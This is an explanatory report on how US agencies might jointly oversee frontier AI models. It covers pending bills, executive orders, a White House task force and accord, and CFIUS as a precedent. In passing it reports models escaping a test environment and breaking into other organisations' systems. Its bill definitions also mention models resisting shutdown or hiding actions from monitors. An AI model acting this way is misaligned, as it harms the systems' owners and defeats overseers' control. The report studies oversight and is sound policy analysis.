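# Cross-agency bodies for overseeing advanced AI: structure, legal powers and limits

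## What a cross-agency AI oversight body is and where its power comes from

A cross-agency AI oversight body is a government body through which several agencies jointly oversee the most capable AI models. In some of these bodies, officials only meet, share information and agree on advice, and each agency then decides whether to act under its own powers. Others can issue binding orders, for example to suspend a model. Governments already use both kinds in fields that cross departmental lines, such as foreign investment and financial stability. In the United States, building one for AI became a practical matter in 2026, when members of Congress drafted several competing designs and the executive branch began to act without waiting for any of them.

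The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A law needs a more precise definition, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The bill defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained such a model or begun to.

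### Why one model concerns several agencies

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. These flaws are coding mistakes that let an outsider read files, steal passwords or take over a machine. With the same model, a company could find a flaw and repair it, or a criminal or foreign intelligence service could find it first and break in. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a marked change among Trump administration officials to the announcement of Mythos. They had spent the preceding months dismissing national-security worries about AI.

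Four parts of the government have an immediate interest in such a model. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI models. The Department of Homeland Security helps the owners of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend their networks, mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Intelligence agencies need to know whether a rival state has stolen the model or built its equal. They also use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign computers. The Defense Department has reasons both to repair flaws and to exploit them, since it runs networks that others attack and mounts its own cyber operations.

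These interests can conflict. CISA will usually want a flaw fixed at once, while an intelligence agency may prefer to keep it secret for a few months. Commerce officials have to consider American companies that sell abroad. Each agency also holds information that the others lack, so a decision that one agency makes alone is likely to rest on incomplete information.

An accident in July 2026 drew in more of the government. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI developers. Nobody had exported or sold anything, but the Justice Department ordinarily handles computer intrusion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which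 enforces consumer-protection law, can also get involved if a company has misled its customers about security.

Days later Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill addresses the problem of shared responsibility by having the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, decide whether a serious incident has occurred and what the company must do. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the decision. The bill gives the Secretary of Defense no stated role. Homeland Security would therefore be the lead agency, meaning that it would hold the legal power to decide even though others have a right to be heard.

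### Statutes, executive orders and promises

A committee of officials, however senior, has power over a private company only if it has been given that power, usually by Congress through a statute.

A statute can give an agency strong enforcement powers and impose duties on companies. Under the Kill Switch bill, Homeland Security could take testimony under oath, subpoena documents, inspect premises to confirm that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying the emergency provisions. If a company ignores a subpoena, the agency must normally ask a court to enforce it before the company can be punished. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to pay an outside auditor to check each year that they had followed it. A statute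 cannot override the Constitution, and it gives officials only the powers granted in its text.

A statute can give an agency power over AI without mentioning AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Older laws are already in force, but Congress wrote them for other purposes. Export law governs who may receive a technology and is poorly suited to judging whether a developer tested its model properly.

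An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds executive branch officials. A president can use one to set up a council, make agencies share information, name a lead agency, or tell a department to start using a power that Congress has already given it. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose a new duty on a private company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power. The next president can also revoke an order with a signature.

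This limit explains the form of the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed at the start of June 2026. The order set up federal reviews of new models, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these reviews are voluntary, so developers can legally decline them. An executive order can do more where a statute already exists. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

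That leaves voluntary commitments, which are promises by the companies themselves. Frontier developers have made some large ones, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists three in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*: Meta undertook to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023. Sanders holds that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour its pledge. That is an advocate's judgment, but such promises are legally weak because the company writes the text, can rewrite it, and usually decides whether the triggering condition has been met.

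Breaking a promise can have legal consequences. If a company made the promise to customers, the FTC may treat the breach as a deceptive practice, and if the promise is part of a contract, the other party can sue. Governments can also apply softer pressure through their own purchasing and the prospect of harsher legislation. Officials accept commitments anyway because a company can give a government tester access within a week, whereas a statute may take years. The White House task force on AI, for example, works largely through such commitments.

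### Rules, orders and what a court does

An agency with a statutory power can generally use it by issuing rules or orders. A rule sets future requirements for everyone who fits a description, while an order applies to a named party and rests on findings about that party. The Kill Switch bill provides for both. Homeland Security would issue a rule requiring every covered company to maintain the technical means to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It could then order a particular company to do some of those things immediately.

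American law requires different kinds of fairness for decisions about particular parties and measures that apply to everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city charging particular landowners for paving their street had to give them a hearing. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it required no individual hearing when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The reasoning is that a measure affecting everyone meets political resistance, while a single target has only the hearing to protect it.

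When agencies make rules today, they use notice and comment in place of a hearing. The FRONTIER Act adopts this procedure by reference to section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may send in objections, and the agency must consider them and explain its final choice. This takes months at best. The bill gives the new office 180 days for its main rules, a tight schedule for technical standards that hardly exist yet. An order can go out within hours, which is why every proposal for emergency powers relies on orders. But the official who issues an order has heard from fewer people, often only the company and the agency's own staff, and a mistake falls on a single business.

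A company that thinks an order is unlawful can challenge it in court. The judge decides whether the statute authorised the order, whether the agency followed the required procedure, whether the evidence and the agency's reasons can support the result, and whether the Constitution allows it. The judge does not rerun the agency's tests on the model or decide which policy would be wisest. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided what the statute means themselves, rather than deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They still tend to defer to the agency on technical facts, provided that it explained its reasoning.

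Two provisions in the pending bills show how specific wording can limit an official's power. The FRONTIER Act lets the responsible official "increase" the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but gives no power to lower them. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model below the thresholds, and the official lowered them to cover the company, it would have a strong case that the official lacked the authority to do so. The Kill Switch bill's emergency clause has a comparable limit. Homeland Security may issue an order when it determines that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. Such incidents include a model causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct, interfering with a shutdown instruction, or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The flaw-finding model described above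 has an alarming test score but has done none of these things, so a judge would probably question whether the clause authorized an order.

If the company wins, the court can set the order aside or send it back to the agency for better reasons. A judgment against an order frees the company that sued, while a judgment against a rule can remove it for the whole industry. Either judgment may come too late to matter commercially, so much of the litigation is about what happens in the meantime. A court can put an order on hold after weighing the company's chance of winning, the harm it would suffer by waiting, and the public interest. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order, and it would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also petition the federal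 appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

### The American proposals and the law in December 2026

Most of the American debate runs through a handful of texts.

- The *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a Senate bill numbered S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.
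- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026, would give CAISI a basis in statute and displace state laws on AI development for three years.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026 and which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would place rulemaking and the licensing of private assessors under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
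- Trahan's revisions to that bill, which she put forward in November 2026, are proposals that Congress has not adopted.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Lieu and Moran introduced on July 23, 2026 and the House has not passed, would let Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on September 23, 2026 and which then had no bill number, as Roll Call noted in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
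- The SAFE AI Act is so far an outline, which the office of Representative Sara Jacobs published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on November 19.

The second and third entries are closely related. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the larger framework of the June draft. The office in charge changed between the draft and the bill. Under the draft, a CAISI director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce would oversee evaluations of AI systems, as DLA Piper explained in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the later bill does not mention CAISI.

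As of December 5, 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and must be reintroduced. Cappelletti reported that the Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder measures. So no federal agency has a general statutory power to audit or license frontier developers, or to suspend a model because it is dangerous. Federal officials have export controls, other laws of general scope, and any measures companies agree to.

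The binding laws written specifically for frontier models are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted them, with a focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines California's Senate Bill 53 a year after its passage.

Both Obernolte–Trahan texts would displace much of this state law, an effect called preemption. The sponsors argue that one national standard is better than a patchwork of state laws. Roll Call quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that such standards "belong" at the federal level, with state attorneys general still able to enforce them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum.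 Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower on this point. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave alone generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors. The timing could still leave a gap, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment before their first federal safety framework was due. If the state duties ended on enactment, neither the state nor the federal duties would bind companies for some months.

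## Four ways to structure the body

Congress has given no federal agency general power over frontier developers, so the main US cross-agency body in December 2026 is a group of officials whom the president brought together from other jobs. The pending bills would add a more permanent body. Lawmakers can choose among a task force that coordinates, a lead agency that decides after hearing from others, a committee whose members decide together, and a new department. The choice matters most when agencies disagree, because each structure gives the final decision to someone different.

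Lawmakers who favor different designs agree that Congress should act. On September 16, 2026, ten House members, including Trahan, Obernolte, Lieu and Jacobs, wrote to House leaders calling the recent AI incidents "warning shots". In the passages published in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), a release from Trahan's office, they asked for stronger oversight, security and transparency but did not choose between the designs. The White House moved before Congress, which seemed unlikely to act until after the November elections, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), a News From The States report published twelve days after the letter.

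### A coordinating task force

President Trump announced the White House Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The force's members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

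The force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. That started a 120-day term, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, so the term should end in mid-February 2027. By then the force owes the president a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to evaluate risk in three areas:

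- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

Kupor told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that he and Clayton would divide the work informally. He would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, while Clayton would keep watch over the intelligence agencies.

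The members can recommend a policy, but the president decides whether to adopt it, and each agency still acts under its own statutes. For example, Ferguson's seat does not give the force the FTC's powers. Groups of this kind normally borrow staff from their members' agencies. They also have little money of their own, because Congress regularly includes a clause in its spending laws that bars agencies from jointly funding an interagency group unless Congress approves.

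What the force can do is hold companies to promises, and its main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29. The accord runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes making sure that they do not break into other systems.
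2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company repairs what they find.

The accord had no deadlines, but on December 3 the force and the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

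These pledges are voluntary, and the accord created no regulatory requirement. Stan points out that the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and meet the deadline before anyone has examined a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The force cannot fine any of the six companies for missing a date, and the pledges don't cover developers that never signed.

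Kupor and other officials think the pledges have more legal weight than this suggests. They told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. If an auditor told a board that the company's safety controls had failed, and the company kept telling investors that they worked, shareholders could sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate. This gives companies a real incentive to be honest, but securities law protects investors. It gives no remedy to a hospital whose network a model has damaged, and officials could not use it to stop a dangerous model that the company had described accurately.

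The force has moved quickly. It had dates from six companies just over nine weeks after the accord, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still in committee. Its weakness is that it can settle serious disagreements only by taking them to the president, and its members do disagree. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews, which have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. A group like this can easily end up choosing whatever no member strongly opposes. The force also has only 120 days, and the last company deadline falls about two weeks before its term ends.

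### A lead agency

Trahan has called the existing federal arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Her FRONTIER Act would put one department, Commerce, in charge by law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, keep a public register of developers, receive reports of safety incidents, and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private assessors that judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate.

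According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, while the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would enforce the reporting and verification duties through civil penalties. The Under Secretary, the official with the most technical knowledge, would therefore only advise on emergency suspensions and restrictions.

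Another provision would give Commerce an unusually strong lead by making the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company would then know whose order to obey. But Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch bill would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, and some incidents would fall under both bills. To pass both, Congress would have to decide which department prevailed.

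Other agencies have a smaller role. The summary includes no duty to consult Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies before an emergency order. The Under Secretary would have to set up procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but these would advise only on granting and revoking IVO licenses. Commerce could ask other agencies for help, but because it wouldn't have to, an official in a hurry could suspend a model without learning that an intelligence agency was using it, or leave one running because nobody had passed on a warning.

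The bill also includes little about staff and money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism in its title, and the sponsors' summary includes no funding provision. The June draft, however, authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology. An authorization doesn't provide the money, which Congress must appropriate separately, but it gives an office a figure to request.

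The sponsors may be counting on the IVOs to keep the federal office small, since companies would hire them to do much of the technical work. The Under Secretary would still need enough specialists, rather than a handful of generalists, to tell a good assessor from a bad one. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill requires the office to find that "every element" of an applicant's plan is adequate before licensing the applicant, and to revoke a license if new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete.

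Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms all the other under secretaries of Commerce. The LessWrong post attributes this to a quirk of naming, because the new bill gave the June draft's CAISI director a grander title but kept the same method of appointment. The method matters more than the title because it makes the official easy to appoint quickly and dependent on one politician. It also raises a constitutional question about which officers a department head may appoint.

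Trahan's November 2026 revisions would instead use an assistant secretary confirmed by the Senate. Assistant secretaries normally rank below under secretaries, but a confirmed one would have faced public questioning and would have a standing with Congress that a Secretary's own appointee lacks. Confirmation takes time, however, and the post could stay empty or be held by a temporary official while the Senate considered a nominee.

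An older bill shows how a lead agency can bring others in. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would have sat in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. The office would have worked with eight named bodies:

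- the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration
- the Department of Homeland Security and CISA
- the Department of Health and Human Services
- the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department
- the Commerce Department's own export-control bureau and standards institute

Each of the eight would have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. That flexibility matters because frontier developers pay far more than the government does. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

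The Under Secretary would still have made the final decisions, including whether to block a model's release. The U.S. Senate bill required coordination with the other agencies during a review only as the Under Secretary "determines appropriate", so none of them had a veto. A blocked developer could have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model's resistance to its developer's control would have fallen outside the office's authority unless it also posed one of those risks.

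Any lead agency brings its own outlook to the job. Commerce exists largely to help American business, so its leaders may hesitate to suspend a product that earns billions abroad. Homeland Security might have the opposite bias, because it would take the blame for an attack and gain little from a successful product. Borrowed staff and a duty to consult can ensure that the lead agency hears the opposing view, but it can still reject that view.

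### A committee whose members decide jointly

A joint committee is made up of the heads of several agencies, and the law gives the final decision to the group rather than to any single agency. The United States already has committees of this kind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) watches for threats to the financial system. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the Sanders–Casar bill each give the deciding power to a single department instead. No AI committee of this kind has a track record, so the case for one depends on how the voting would work.

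A committee of five, with members from Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and the intelligence agencies, could decide by majority or unanimous vote whether to suspend a model. If the model is dangerous and each member, judging separately, has a 90 percent chance of voting to suspend it, a majority would do so about 99 percent of the time. All five would do so only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Real members share evidence and influence one another, so the gap would be smaller, but a unanimity rule still lets one mistaken or self-interested member keep a dangerous model running.

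The effect reverses if the committee has to approve a model before release, because a unanimity rule would then let any one member block the release. Drafters therefore have to decide both how many votes the committee needs and what happens when members fail to agree. One workable approach is to let the chair alone issue a short-term emergency order and require a majority to extend it. The government could then act on the night of an incident without leaving one official in control for months.

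The committee would probably draw its staff from the member agencies, with a small permanent office in one of them. The agency that ran that office would gain influence, because its staff would write the first draft of most decisions. Agency heads have little time for technical papers, so their deputies would do much of the work. A deputy without authority to commit the agency would have to ask the agency head first.

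A joint committee would have information that a single department might lack, and a company could not escape a restriction by winning over one secretary. But because the members would share responsibility, Congress would find it harder to determine who was to blame for a bad decision. An agency that lost a vote might also act alone under an older statute. Commerce, for example, could still use export controls. To keep agencies from bypassing the committee's votes, the law creating it would need a clause that closes off other legal routes, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

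### A new department

Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new board would give it scientific and technical advice, but the department would write the rules. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before beginning development and get the department's final approval before public deployment. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

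The bill would ban superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Officials would have to devise a test for each characteristic, and some would be hard to define. Many current models can write a false statement if a user asks for one in a story, so the department would have to decide when that ability becomes a banned capacity to deceive.

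A department would have its own budget and career staff, and a secretary in the Cabinet. The secretary would not have to weigh AI safety against export promotion or border security, and Congress would know whom to call when something went wrong. A department devoted to AI might also attract people who would not join a small office inside Commerce.

A new department would be hard to set up. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it combined 22 agencies that already had offices and employees. An AI department could take over CAISI and a few other groups, but it would have to hire most of its experts from the companies it would regulate, or compete with those companies for them. Delays would matter more under the Sanders–Casar bill, because its pause on advanced development would continue throughout the start-up period. If the Senate took six months to confirm a secretary,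 or Congress delayed the first budget, the pause would last longer for reasons unrelated to safety. Supporters of a pause may accept that, but it gives opponents of the pause a strong reason to vote against the department as well.

Some groups that share the sponsors' concerns have not supported the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A new department would still have to coordinate and bargain with the intelligence agencies and CISA, which would keep their own information and duties.

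### Dividing the work or concentrating it

Kupor has suggested that the task force may recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies instead of creating a new department, although he told Curi that it was too early to know. He argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Officials who assumed "a static set of knowledge", he argued, would write rules with unintended consequences, and rigid legislation could be obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

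Dividing oversight among existing regulators has advantages besides speed. A bank examiner knows how a faulty model could damage a bank, and a medical regulator knows what evidence a diagnostic tool needs. Their agencies already have inspectors, legal powers and years of experience with the industry. Each can adjust the rules for its own field, and a mistaken rule in one field does not bind AI users in the others. A company also cannot weaken all oversight by capturing a single regulator.

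Kupor's argument about obsolescence is weaker against a law that lets officials update its requirements. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years. These reviews would not solve every problem, since the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

Dividing oversight among existing agencies also leaves a gap before deployment, where a frontier developer's work is most distinctive. Existing regulators mostly deal with a model once it is used in their field. OpenAI's July 2026 accident began in a testing environment, before any bank or medical regulator had reason to look. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.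 Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. A single office that received all these reports could look for a common cause, while several agencies with one or two reports each might treat them as unrelated accidents.

Scarce expertise is another reason to have a single office. Few people can test a frontier model well, and ten agencies that each hired three of them might achieve less than one office with thirty. Casar adds that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

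The two positions can be combined. One office could oversee how companies develop, test and secure frontier models, while existing agencies regulate what banks, hospitals and other users do with them. Of the designs above, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this arrangement. Kupor's case is persuasive for the uses of AI, where agencies already have knowledge and powers, but much less persuasive for the development of frontier models, because nobody has yet shown which existing agency would oversee it.

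### The place of the states

States could still regulate AI alongside a federal lead agency unless Congress preempted their laws. In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, and an executive order the next month made that his administration's policy. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws will require a bipartisan compromise despite this pressure. The president can tell federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

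The compromise changed between the Obernolte–Trahan drafts. LawAI, a legal research group, said that Congress should not pass the June draft as written but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed the preemption clause. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this answered the central objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which now supports the bill. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to preemption and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

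According to the sponsors' summary, the clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on subjects that the federal rules would cover, which might suggest that existing obligations would survive. But the summary also says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which are already enacted. If Congress meant to displace these statutes, it would do well to say so explicitly, because a state would argue that its older law was not "new".

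How much the country would lose depends partly on what those laws require. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The country would lose little in the short run if similar federal duties replaced these modest state ones. The greater loss would be the states' freedom to impose stronger duties later, especially if the federal office proved timid or understaffed.

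State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcing the federal law. Those who opted in to receive developers' reports could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting and verification rules. This is a useful safeguard because a state could still sue if the federal government declined to act against a favored company. Most state attorneys general are elected, and none of them answers to the Secretary of Commerce. The June draft weakened this safeguard because federal officials could freeze and override a state's lawsuit at any time by filing their own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The summary of the July bill describes no such override, though it also gives the states no role in emergency orders.

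Trahan's November revisions would go further and let states keep stronger laws. Federal law would then set a minimum, and a developer operating nationally would in practice have to meet the strictest state's requirements. This would protect the public better if the federal office failed, but it would give up much of the uniformity that attracted supporters of preemption to the bill. The change could be hard for Obernolte to accept because he is a longtime supporter of preemption, according to LawAI.

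### The four structures compared

| Structure | American example | Who decides | Staff and money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating task force | Super Intelligence Force | The president, and each agency under its own laws | Normally borrowed from members' agencies | Cannot compel a company; 120-day term |
| Lead agency | FRONTIER Act; 2024 Senate bill | One department, led by Commerce officials in both bills | FRONTIER Act summary: no funding provision. 2024 bill: loaned staff and up to 50 special hires | One department's outlook dominates |
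| Joint committee | CFIUS and FSOC in other fields | The members, under a voting rule | Members' staff and a small permanent office | Delay, deadlock and shared blame |
| New department | Sanders–Casar bill | The department, with advice from a scientific board | Its own, mostly built from scratch | Slow start, during which the bill's pause continues |

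## How joint decisions work in foreign investment and financial regulation

The agencies on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) seek consensus on whether a foreign purchase threatens national security, but only the president can forbid a deal. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) votes on whether to place a large financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each body has lost an important lawsuit to a company.

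### A CFIUS case from filing to decision

A president set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975, much as a president later set up the White House task force on AI. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block deals, and in 2007 it wrote the committee into statute. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other full members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two White House offices, one for trade and one for science.

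The statute, section 4565 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets out the course of a case:

1. The buyer and the American company file a notice of their deal, or a short declaration that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Most filings are voluntary, but some deals involving sensitive technology or foreign governments require one. Treasury names a lead agency for the case.
2. CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice. The Director of National Intelligence, who has no vote, must deliver an analysis of the threat within the first 30.
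3. If concerns remain, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.
4. At any point, the lead agency can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the companies accept conditions that reduce the risk.
5. If no conditions would be enough and the companies will not give up the deal, CFIUS refers it to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision.

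A CFIUS case that uses all the time allowed takes 120 days. CFIUS can suspend a pending deal while examining it and can impose conditions, but only the president can prohibit the deal or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought. The president must first find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and conclude that other laws do not offer adequate protection. Courts may not review those findings.

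Presidents seldom use this power. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted nine presidential decisions on 2,263 notices over ten years, or about one in 250. The threat of a prohibition still gives companies a reason to negotiate. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, CFIUS cleared 15 after adopting conditions, known as mitigation measures. Companies abandoned another seven deals because CFIUS saw no workable conditions or because they refused the ones it proposed. Typical conditions limit who may see a technology, keep facilities in the United States, or put a government-approved security officer inside the company. At the end of 2025, CFIUS members were monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and they made 40 site visits that year.

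The deadlines can be restarted or paused. Companies withdrew 61 of the 2025 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to consider the conditions, and a new notice starts a new review period. Three gaps in government funding between October 2025 and April 2026 also paused deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The longest gap affected only parts of Homeland Security but paused deadlines for the whole committee, which shows that a joint body can stall when Congress fails to fund one of its members.

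The statute also has a procedure for disagreement. A member who sees an unresolved danger must recommend action and support the recommendation with an analysis of the threat, the weak points it could exploit and the likely consequences. If the committee cannot reach consensus, members who favor a different course must explain why in writing. The president can then weigh the competing reasons instead of seeing only a compromise, but the outcome is still not predictable. In December 2024, for example, the members could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, but President Trump ordered a new review and allowed it in June under a security agreement.

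### What *Ralls* required

In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. It did not ask CFIUS first. That September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and the company sued.

In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that it could not review the president's judgment about national security, but said it could decide whether the government had reached that judgment by a fair procedure. Ralls had owned the companies under state law from the day the purchase closed, so the Fifth Amendment forbade the government to deprive it of that property without due process of law.

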